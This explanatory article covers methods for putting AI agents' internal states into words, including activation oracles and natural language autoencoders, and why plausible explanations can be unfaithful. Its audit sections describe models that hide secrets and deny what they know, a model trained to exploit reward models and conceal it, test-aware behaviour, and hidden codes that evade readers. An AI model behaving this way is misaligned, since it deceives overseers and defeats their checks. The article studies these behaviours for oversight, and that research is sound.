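# Separately Trained Translators and Self-Explaining Agents: How Training Incentives Shape What Is Reported

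## What does it mean to put an agent's internal state into words?

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents today encode their situation as a long list of numbers whose meanings come from training rather than from a programmer. Researchers call this list a latent state or, in a language model, an activation. Some agents use latent states to predict as well as to act. These agents contain a world model, which the survey *World Models* (2026) defines as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on the agent's actions.

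An overseer, meaning the person, team or model that has to judge such an agent and act on the judgement, cannot read the raw numbers. Developers can provide English text instead, either by training the agent to explain itself or by leaving the agent unchanged and training a second model to translate its latent states. The two methods involve different training and give the overseer different reasons to believe the text.

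### A warehouse robot, from camera to wheels

Suppose a warehouse robot carries bins between shelves, steers by camera, and is controlled by an agent from the Dreamer family. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third generation, DreamerV3, which used a single configuration to learn more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced its successor, Dreamer 4, which still learns its behaviour inside a world model. DreamerV3 has three networks. The world model predicts the results of an action, the critic estimates future reward, and the actor, which most of the field calls the policy, picks the action.

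The robot reaches the entrance to aisle 4. Its controller receives the camera image as a grid of brightness values. An encoder compresses the image into a set of numbers, *z*, that represents the present moment. Another set, *h*, serves as memory. At every step, a sequence model computes a new *h* from the old *h*, the old *z* and the last action. Together, *h* and *z* make up the latent state. In the implementation that *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested, *z* has 1,024 numbers and *h* has 512, so everything the controller retains about aisle 4 must fit into 1,536 numbers.

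The agent can also predict future states in a loop the field calls "imagining." A dynamics predictor predicts the next *z* from *h* alone, with no new image. The actor proposes an action for the predicted state, the memory moves on one step, and the predictor runs again, while two small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. DreamerV3 uses this loop in training, where the actor and critic learn from imagined sequences with a horizon of 16 steps. When deployed, its actor chooses an action directly from the current latent state and does not look ahead. Other agents also imagine when deployed and compare several plans before moving. Suppose the warehouse robot imagines in both settings. It simulates two routes, one down aisle 4 and one around it, and the route around gets the higher predicted return. The robot then outputs a pair of wheel speeds.

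Nothing in that chain is language, and the training objective doesn't involve language either. It rewards the world model for reconstructing the camera image, predicting reward and the end of an episode, and keeping latent states predictable from one step to the next. A network can do all this without setting aside any number for "pallet" or "wet floor". This has a practical consequence for robots that plan towards a picture of the goal. According to *Grounded World Model* (2026), existing world models predict in a purely visual latent space, so an imagined future cannot be compared directly with an instruction in words.

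An agent's internal state may well contain the information needed to describe it in a sentence. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) fitted linear probes, which are simple weighted sums, to the hidden states of two world models that had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The probes recovered object positions and scores. When Zhang shifted the hidden states along the directions the probes had found, the models' predictions changed in a correlated way, which suggests that the models use this information. However, results from two old video games are weak evidence about an agent in a warehouse. A probe also recovers only the quantity its builder chose to look for, so someone would have to suspect that the floor was wet before a probe could detect it.

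Pictures come somewhat closer to conveying an agent's internal state. Dreamer's decoder turns a latent state back into an image, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) builds explanations out of such images. It adds a reverse world model, which generates the scene the agent would have needed to see to take the action the user wanted. In the study, 70 people watched a deliberately brittle agent fail to make coffee in a game world where the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. They then picked the cause from 16 possible combinations. Participants who saw the generated images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. But a picture shows a whole scene, and the viewer still has to work out which part mattered.

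### The explanation head and the separate translator

An explanation head is a set of output layers that developers attach to the robot's own network. Like the actor, it takes in the latent state, but it produces text, such as "going around because the floor in aisle 4 is wet". The robot is then a self-explaining agent, because the same trained network produces both its actions and its explanations. Dynalang, the agent in *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023), is similar. It extends DreamerV3 to take in language and optionally to produce it. An explanation head has to produce text specifically about the agent's own state or choice.

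To build a separate translator, developers freeze the robot's weights, record its latent states and train a second model to turn them into text. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built one for a real robot arm in *From Foresight to Forethought*. They trained a DreamerV3 world model on recordings of the arm picking up cups and bags of crisps, then froze it. They fed its predicted latent states through one linear layer into Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open language model that accepts images, in place of the usual image input. They fine-tuned that layer and the language model on human-written narrations, for instance that the robot grasps the cup by the handle. The researchers themselves judged 82% of the resulting narrations correct. GPT-4o, without this fine-tuning, scored 35% when it described images decoded from the world model's predictions, and only 52% with real camera images. Some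 of the gap therefore comes from the fine-tuning rather than from reading latent states.

A further test on the same arm suggests a reason to put latent states into words. The system narrated six candidate plans, and the language model chose the one that best fitted the instruction. On familiar instructions, a classifier that judged the latent states without words did equally well, with success rates of 70 to 80% on three tasks. When the researchers changed the instructions, for example by adding that the cup's handle was oily, the classifier fell to between 0 and 20%, while the narrating system stayed between 60 and 80%. Each figure is based on 20 trials, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference is large.

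The two designs follow an older division in interpretability research. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) contrast models whose architecture supplies the explanation with post-hoc methods applied to a finished model. They also describe an emerging approach in which one model outputs both a prediction and an explanation. The separate translator is a post-hoc method, and the explanation head belongs to the emerging approach. They worry that, in all of these approaches, false but convincing explanations create unwarranted confidence in the system.

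### What a gradient changes

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Training starts from a loss, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient measures, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The training program calculates the gradient backwards from the output, through every layer that contributed to it, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A loss on the robot's text can therefore change the explanation head as well as the encoder and memory, which the actor also relies on.

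Suppose one shared weight in the robot's perception is 0.50 and the step size is 0.01. For this weight, the action loss has a slope of 2 and the explanation loss has a slope of −5. Training on driving actions alone lowers the weight to 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Joint training adds the two losses, so the slopes sum to −3 and the explanation loss makes the weight rise instead, to 0.53.

A stop-gradient prevents this. It passes its input on unchanged when the network runs but is treated as a constant, with slope zero, when gradients are calculated. If developers place one between the latent state and the explanation head, the head can still use all 1,536 numbers and learn from its errors, while the shared weight moves to 0.48, as it would without the head. Stop-gradients are routine in world-model agents. Hafner and colleagues use them in DreamerV3's loss, and also used them in an experiment that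 blocked either the reward and value gradients or the image-reconstruction gradients from shaping the latent states. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. The agents in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) have a detached reward predictor, which learns from task rewards without its gradients changing the world model.

But the block covers only one path. If developers add the overseer's rating of the explanation to the robot's reward, the rating still reaches the actor through that reward. DreamerV3's actor learns to make an action more likely when the return exceeds the critic's estimate, regardless of where the extra return comes from. So even if the block works perfectly, the robot could still learn to drive in ways that are easy to justify.

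### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the robot goes around aisle 4, where the floor is wet and a worker is standing at the entrance, and the explanation is "I went around to keep clear of the worker." Most overseers would accept that. The developers then replay the scene in simulation. The robot still goes around when they remove the worker, but it drives straight in when they put the worker back and dry the floor. The wet floor caused the detour, so the explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

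In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Training a text generator on explanations written by people does not guarantee faithfulness either, whether the generator is an explanation head or a separate translator.

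Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, may help explain why a trained system would drift towards plausible explanations. They start from the purposes that explanations serve among people. Some explanations help the listener learn or find a fault, while others justify and persuade. Persuasion is the explainer's goal, whereas the person who asked wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it, even when it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that plausibility is better seen as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation.

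They illustrate this with an invented film-review classifier, in which a selector picks out words from a review and a predictor judges the review from those words alone. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. In training, "Iran" has become a strong sign of a negative review. But the developers trained the selector to imitate reasons that people gave, and people avoid citing a country as a reason. So the selector reaches "negative" because of "Iran" and passes on the word "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" flips the verdict. The training target favoured a presentable reason, though nobody intended to build a deceptive classifier. The robot's sentence about the worker could arise in the same way, if raters like explanations that show consideration for staff and find talk of floor reflections odd.

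Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. There is no settled way to measure even this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

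### Four choices that define a design

Whoever builds an explanation system for the robot has to decide four things. The table gives the usual answers for each design.

| Choice | Explanation head on the agent | Separate translator of frozen latent states |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation objective change the agent's weights? | Yes under joint training; no for the shared network if a stop-gradient sits before the head | No |
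| What are explanations scored against? | Often human ratings or human-written reasons; known facts or prediction of behaviour are possible | Known facts, human-written descriptions, reconstruction of the latent state, or prediction of behaviour |
| Does the agent's reward depend on what the explanation says? | Yes if the overseer's rating enters the reward; otherwise no | No while the agent stays frozen; yes if later training rewards the agent for its translated states |
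| Does the policy read the explanation? | Only if developers feed the text back in as input | Not by default; developers can connect it |

The scoring row allows the most variation. Human ratings, as noted above, reward plausibility. Developers can instead score the text against known facts, for example by putting a pallet in aisle 4 and checking whether the text mentions it. Activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, learn from questions with known answers. Scoring against known facts works only for facts that the developers can check. The SmartVault, a thought experiment about a guarded diamond, illustrates this limit.

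Reconstruction needs no human judgement. Another network tries to rebuild the 1,536 numbers from the text alone, and the loss is the distance between the rebuilt and original numbers. Natural language autoencoders work this way. But text can carry information in ways that no reader would notice. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation and found signs of it in text classifiers that highlight the words they rely on. Another model, given only the pattern of highlighting and not the words, could predict one classifier's verdicts on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

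Developers can test how well an explanation predicts behaviour by giving it to a reader and asking what the robot will do in a given scene. The sentence about the worker fails this test, because a reader would wrongly expect the robot to enter the aisle once the worker has left. Showing that an explanation helps people with some other task is weaker evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users do their task but would not describe how the model decides. In the coffee study, Singh and colleagues showed that their images help people find what went wrong, and that people who saw them trusted the agent more, but neither result establishes that the images are faithful to the policy.

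Real systems combine these answers. Wu and colleagues did not use the narrations to update the world model's weights, and the arm's policy learned by imitating demonstrations, so no reward depended on the narrations. But the narrations determine which of the policy's plans the arm carries out. People wrote the training narrations to match the camera recordings, so the translator learned to produce what a human viewer would have reported, even if the latent state contained more.

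## How does a separately trained translator work?

No dictionary pairs latent states with English sentences, so training a translator requires another source of correct answers. The robot arm's translator learned from human narrations, which take a lot of work to write. To avoid relying on narrators, some researchers compare the beliefs that a message and a sentence would produce in a listener, some ask questions whose answers they already know, and some check whether a second network can rebuild the latent state from the text.

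### Matching beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies pairs of agents that cooperate by sending each other vectors of 64 numbers. Training shaped these messages only through the agents' shared reward, so they look nothing like words, and the paper calls the code "neuralese". In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. A person looking at the numbers cannot tell whether the cars are reporting their coordinates at every step or only signaling when they enter and leave the intersection.

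Ordinary machine translation learns from texts that exist in both languages, and here there are none. Pairing each message with whatever a person said in the same position is unreliable, since the person may have been talking about something else. Andreas and colleagues instead treat a message and a sentence as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. Write *x* for the speaker's situation, *y* for what the listener sees and *m* for the message. Using Bayes' rule, a listener can work out a probability for every situation the speaker might be in:

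β(*m*, *y*) = p(*x* | *m*, *y*)

The mismatch between the message and a candidate sentence *s* is then

q(*m*, *s*) = E[ KL( β(*m*, *y*) ‖ β(*s*, *y*) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. E is an average over the situations in which the message and the sentence are likely to occur. The translation of *m* is the sentence with the smallest mismatch.

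Suppose two warehouse robots exchange messages like this, and one message leaves the listener believing there is an 80% chance that the sender is in aisle 4 and a 20% chance that it is in aisle 5. When human drivers do the same job, "I'm at aisle 4" leaves a listener with a 90/10 belief, and "on my way" leaves a 50/50 belief. The divergences from the robot listener's belief are about 0.04 and 0.19, so the program picks "I'm at aisle 4", even though it makes the listener a little too confident.

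Calculating these beliefs requires the probability of each message in each situation. For the agents, the program can learn these probabilities from their behaviour. For people, Andreas and colleagues fitted a small network to records of the words people had used in each situation. They estimated the average from samples because summing over every possible situation would take too long.

Andreas and colleagues designed their translator to give the listener the right belief, not just to prompt the right action, and they use an example to explain why. One language has a name for every shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the shape. Translating "hexagon" as "few" gets the listener to pull the correct lever but leaves a false belief about the shape. An overseer who wants to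 understand an agent needs the true belief. Aiming for it lowers performance by only a limited amount. In a simplified game with a single message and rewards between 0 and 1, a mismatch of at most *D* lowers the expected reward by at most √(2*D*). This limit is about 0.3 for the aisle 4 message, which is quite loose.

The experiments covered three tasks, which were picking out one of two colours, picking out one of two bird photographs, and playing the driving game. For the driving game, paid workers played close to 400 rounds and exchanged more than 2,000 messages. In the main test, a listener received a translated message and two situations, and had to guess which one the speaker had been in. The human listener was simulated by a model that agreed with real people 77% of the time on this game. It guessed correctly 57% of the time with belief matching, 45% with the ordinary translation criterion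 and 50% with random sentences. Agents that shared a code scored 85%, so belief matching conveyed some of the information but lost most of it. Belief matching also did better on the colour and bird tasks, which are easier because there is only one thing to communicate.

An advantage of the method is that Andreas and colleagues developed it on agents with no language at all. But it translates messages that one agent sends to another, and it can only choose among phrases that people have used in the same game. They suggest that it could extend to any network with an encoder and a decoder by treating the encoding as a message. In the warehouse robot, *h* and *z* would then be a message from the perception layers to the actor, but people would still have to do the robot's job and talk while doing it.

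### Asking questions with known answers

Language models make it possible to translate activations into free text rather than a fixed list of phrases. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) define the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in *LatentQA*. They fine-tune a second language model, the decoder, on activations paired with questions and answers, much as developers train models to answer questions about pictures.

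The researchers know the right answers because they wrote the instructions that determine them. They tell the target model to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, then run a conversation and record the activations. The decoder receives the activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In some examples, the activations come only from the user's message or the reply, so the decoder has to rely on the instruction's effect on these later activations.

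Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders of this kind on a much broader mixture. An oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder question marks, and a question in plain English. Like any language model, the oracle turns each piece of text into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. At layer 1, the program changes the vector *p* at each placeholder by adding the recorded activation *v*, rescaled to the same length:

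*p*′ = *p* + ‖*p*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

If the placeholder's vector has length 4 and the activation has length 200, the program divides the activation by 50 before adding it. This preserves the activation's direction but not its original length, which lets the oracle handle activations from different layers without separate adjustments. The oracle then processes the altered vectors like any other text.

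The training set has about a million examples. Some are the LatentQA conversations. Others come from seven existing classification datasets, which Karvonen and colleagues turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The largest part is context prediction, in which the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) and must produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after. These examples are easy to make because any text already contains the answers. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took only 10 GPU-hours.

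Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on four auditing tasks, in which another model has something to hide. Three involve secrets:

- In Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model.
- In Secret Side Constraint, the model follows an encoded instruction and does not reveal it. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.
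- In User Gender, the model adapts its answers to the user's gender but denies knowing it. Here too the oracle beat the earlier methods that look inside the model.

For the remaining task, they fine-tuned models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and gave the oracle the difference between the models' activations before and after. The oracle averaged 2 out of 5, the same as a specialised tool. Under the grading rules, a score of 2 means it identified the subject of the fine-tuning but not that anything was wrong with the model.

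These are good results for a general-purpose tool asked a single question, especially since no oracle had seen activations from a fine-tuned model during training. They are less impressive as a basis for trust, because an overseer who relied on the Taboo oracle would get a wrong answer about four times out of five. The oracle also beat methods that only involve talking to the model on two of the three secret-keeping tasks, but not on the third, so reading activations isn't always better than a well-chosen prompt.

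### When oracles guess

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports much less favourable results from testing the publicly released Qwen3 oracles on problems unlike those they had trained on. The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pushed for specifics, the answers were confident but made up. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers in those tests were too generic to check.

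Text inversion, the critique's term for recovering the words near an activation, explains many of the apparent successes. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting those words. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered nearby words, which anyone could read in the transcript.

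The researchers therefore devised three tasks in which recovering nearby text would not help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all of them. When a model was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the oracle produced the same handful of numbers for every problem. When a model's written reasoning never mentioned the user, the oracle could not reliably detect whether the model had changed its answer to please the user. When a model was given a logic puzzle with a missing fact, the oracle could not identify what the model was confused about.

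An oracle is also a capable language model, so it can answer from its own knowledge. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models avoid, the oracle's pretraining dominated its answers. A fair test should therefore also give the oracle the question without any activations. The critique recommends this as a standard check, and oracle results seem hard to interpret without it.

The oracles could still detect that someone had artificially shifted a model's activations before the shift was visible in its text, and they did better when choosing between several plausible explanations than when writing their own. The critique describes the problems as probably fixable. To address them, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) trained on text the target model had written itself, improved the conversational data, supplied more layers and changed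 the injection formula. The paper describes the resulting gains as marginal in capability and substantial in ease of use.

Further training can make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles fine-tuned on activations from Taboo models can develop blind spots for particular concepts, rather than getting better at reading those models. A developer who specialises an oracle for one agent would have to check for such blind spots.

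### Rebuilding the activation from text

A translator that is given a question can use it to guess the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, that uses neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two language models. The activation verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor receives only this description and tries to reproduce the original activation. If it succeeds, the description must have contained enough information to identify the activation.

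Both models begin as copies of the target, which itself stays frozen. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, plus a final linear map. If *a* is an activation and *â* is the reconstructor's attempt, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = E[ ‖*a* − *â*‖² ]

This number means little by itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

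FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖*a* − *ā*‖² ]

Here *ā* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average gets an FVE of 0, and a perfect one gets 1. For example, if always outputting the average gives an error of 0.80 and reconstructing from the descriptions gives 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70.

The two models need different kinds of training. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since it has a description as input and a known activation as its target. The verbalizer samples its description one word at a time, so its weights affect the loss only through the probabilities of those words, and it has to learn by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point.

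An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when given one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word, because it has never received such an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one, and train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut. They train the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the reconstruction training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

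The prompt asks Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede biases the summaries in unknown ways. Later training preserves the style of the summaries and may also preserve some of their assumptions about what is worth mentioning.

Training and running the translator both take a lot of compute. The reinforcement stage for Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The translator also produces hundreds of tokens for each activation, so reading all of a long transcript this way is impractical.

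### Use in audits

Anthropic used autoencoders in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, and in one case before the user's text had mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and confirmed this by finding some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

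Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's description, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The result is fairly strong evidence that the description had picked up a cause of the behaviour, although the setting is artificial and the model's behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

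A more demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind dozens of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had an autoencoder but no access to the training data, and in less than 3% with other tools. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

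The best-known results concern unverbalized evaluation awareness, in which a model internally represents its situation as a test but does not write this down. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a grader check the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 showed signs of awareness. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of tests for destructive coding actions, where the model never wrote down any suspicion, and on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

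No one can look up what the model represented, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measured rate of test awareness changed as expected. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing, the rate rose or fell accordingly. When they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same across eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise. These results support using the rate to compare one test with another, but not reading 26% as a probability. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. Finding no awareness with the autoencoder is therefore only weak evidence that the model is unaware.

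In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group, the period of a book, or a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This result is useful because repeating the text could not have produced it.

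### False claims and private codes

The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific claims, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true. They could check only claims about the input text, because there is no text against which to check claims about what the model was "thinking", which an overseer cares about most.

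Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They found that the source text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93% of the claims in these descriptions. One text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three different real names for him, all wrong. A correct claim about the model's internal state would also count as unsupported if the text did not imply it. But that can't explain the invented names, and the percentages are still very high.

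Yet the same descriptions were informative enough for a separate model that saw only the description to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is to be expected, since a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, a description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty still points the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an earlier translator of the same type produced descriptions good enough to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

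More training may not solve this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues applied the same training method to three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps, but some then declined while reconstruction kept improving. They suspect that the translator replaces details useful to an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more.

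Lek and colleagues also point out that the loss can fail to reward a true and useful description. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has it remove the noise, a task in which "east or west" does help. On three models, Flow-NLA preserved much of the gain in information and slowed the growth of false claims.

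Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy: they had another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made checkable claims considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The method is also limited to rewarding claims that can be checked against the text.

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop the kind of private code that Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering the descriptions before the reconstructor saw them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. A code hidden in the exact wording would probably not have survived these changes. Condensing each description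 to a few sentences or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE substantially, but these edits also remove content, so the results are hard to interpret.

The warm start seems to keep the verbalizer and reconstructor from developing a private code. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably have the same effect on their current models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the score a description gets from the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer with the score it gets from an independent reconstructor, which has had no chance to learn such a code.

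### An agent without language

In experiments with oracles and autoencoders, the translator usually starts as a copy of its target, so its weights can already process similar activations and produce English. (Whether being a copy also gives an explainer better access to its target is a separate question.) The warehouse robot's network, by contrast, has never processed a word, so a copy of it could not write a description. A language model taken from elsewhere could write one, but it would start out unable to interpret the robot's 1,536 numbers.

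The oracle's injection formula adds two vectors, so they must also have the same length and the same kind of content. A robot's latent state would first have to pass through a learned adapter. The adapter can be quite simple, since the robot arm's translator worked with a single linear layer.

That system remains the closest thing to a translator for a robot. Nobody appears to have published an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder for the frozen latent states of a robot or a world model that has no language. Most related work puts language into the agent from the start instead:

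- *Grounded World Model* takes a frozen vision encoder from a model trained on both video and language, and trains only the part that predicts what happens next. Its predicted futures can therefore be compared with sentences.
- *LaLa-World* (2026) builds its predictor on a language model, which receives observations and language as input and predicts visual representations.
- LUMOS, one of the systems described in the survey *World Models*, learns robot skills that people can direct with language, although fewer than 1% of its recordings have language labels.

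These designs may make translation easier, but they don't help someone who already has a DreamerV3 robot and wants to know what its latent states contain.

Supervised questions would probably be the easiest training method to apply to robots. In a simulator, developers can wet the floor or drain the battery, record the robot's latent state and ask about it, much as Pan and colleagues ask about instructions that they wrote. As with the oracles, a translator might report a wet floor because it has recovered the camera image, which shows a warning sign, or because its language model associates warehouses with wet floors. Developers would need scenes that look the same on camera but differ in what the robot has stored, for example because it passed a spill ten seconds earlier. They would also need to test the translator with the latent state removed.

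An autoencoder would be harder to build. The reconstructor would have to be a new network that turns text into 1,536 numbers. The warm start would need descriptions of the robot's situation, and the obvious source is captions of its camera images. A verbalizer trained on captions would start by describing what people can see, making it close to what the literature calls a human simulator. Reconstruction training would then have to teach it to describe the rest of the latent state.

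The loss may provide only a weak incentive for that. DreamerV3's latent states must support reconstruction of the whole camera image, so much of their variation may come from lighting, shelving and the robot's position. If the wetness of the floor accounts for 1% of the variance, mentioning it can raise the FVE by only about 0.01, even when the wet floor is the reason for the detour. Exact distances and speeds might improve the reconstruction more, and the verbalizer could use its 500 tokens on those.

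## How is an agent trained to explain itself?

An explanation head gives the warehouse robot a second task, and the simplest way to train both tasks is to add their losses. Write *θ* for the weights that both tasks share, in the encoder and the memory, *φ* for the actor's own weights and *ψ* for those of the explanation head. The joint objective is

L(*θ*, *φ*, *ψ*) = L_task(*θ*, *φ*) + λ · L_expl(*θ*, *ψ*)

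The task loss measures how badly the robot drives. The explanation loss usually measures how far the head's sentence is from a reference sentence. Developers choose λ, which sets how much explaining counts relative to driving. The actor's weights appear only in the task loss and the head's weights only in the explanation loss. The shared weights appear in both, so their gradient has two parts:

∂L/∂*θ* = ∂L_task/∂*θ* + λ · ∂L_expl/∂*θ*

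In the earlier example, the shared weight of 0.50 had a slope of 2 for driving and −5 for explanation, with λ equal to 1. If the developers lower λ to 0.1, the combined slope is 1.5 and the weight falls to 0.485, close to the 0.48 that training on driving alone would produce. At λ = 0.4 the two parts cancel and the weight doesn't change, although lowering it would improve the robot's driving.

A stop-gradient in front of the head removes the second part, and so does freezing the trained robot before adding the head. The head can then use only what the latent state already contains. If driving never required the encoder to distinguish a wet floor from a polished one, the head cannot learn to report the difference, but joint training could teach the encoder to distinguish them.

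### Reasons borrowed from people

Nobody can look up the robot's reasons, so developers need some other source of reference sentences. Early systems took them from people. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) had twelve volunteers play the arcade game Frogger while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of a move and a remark. The researchers turned these into a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any move, so that they would know which kind of sentence was right in each situation. They then trained an encoder-decoder network, a design from machine translation, to produce the sentence from the move and the board before and after it.

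On three maps, between 69 and 80% of the explainer network's sentences matched the right rule, while always giving the most common kind of explanation scored about 20% at best. Training the explainer did not change the agent that played the game. The explainer is a separate network that reads the board and the move, but not the agent's estimates of which moves are good. A high score therefore means that the explainer usually produces what a person would have said about the move. Ehsan and colleagues define a rationalization as an explanation given as if a human had performed the action, and accept that it need not reflect how the agent decided.

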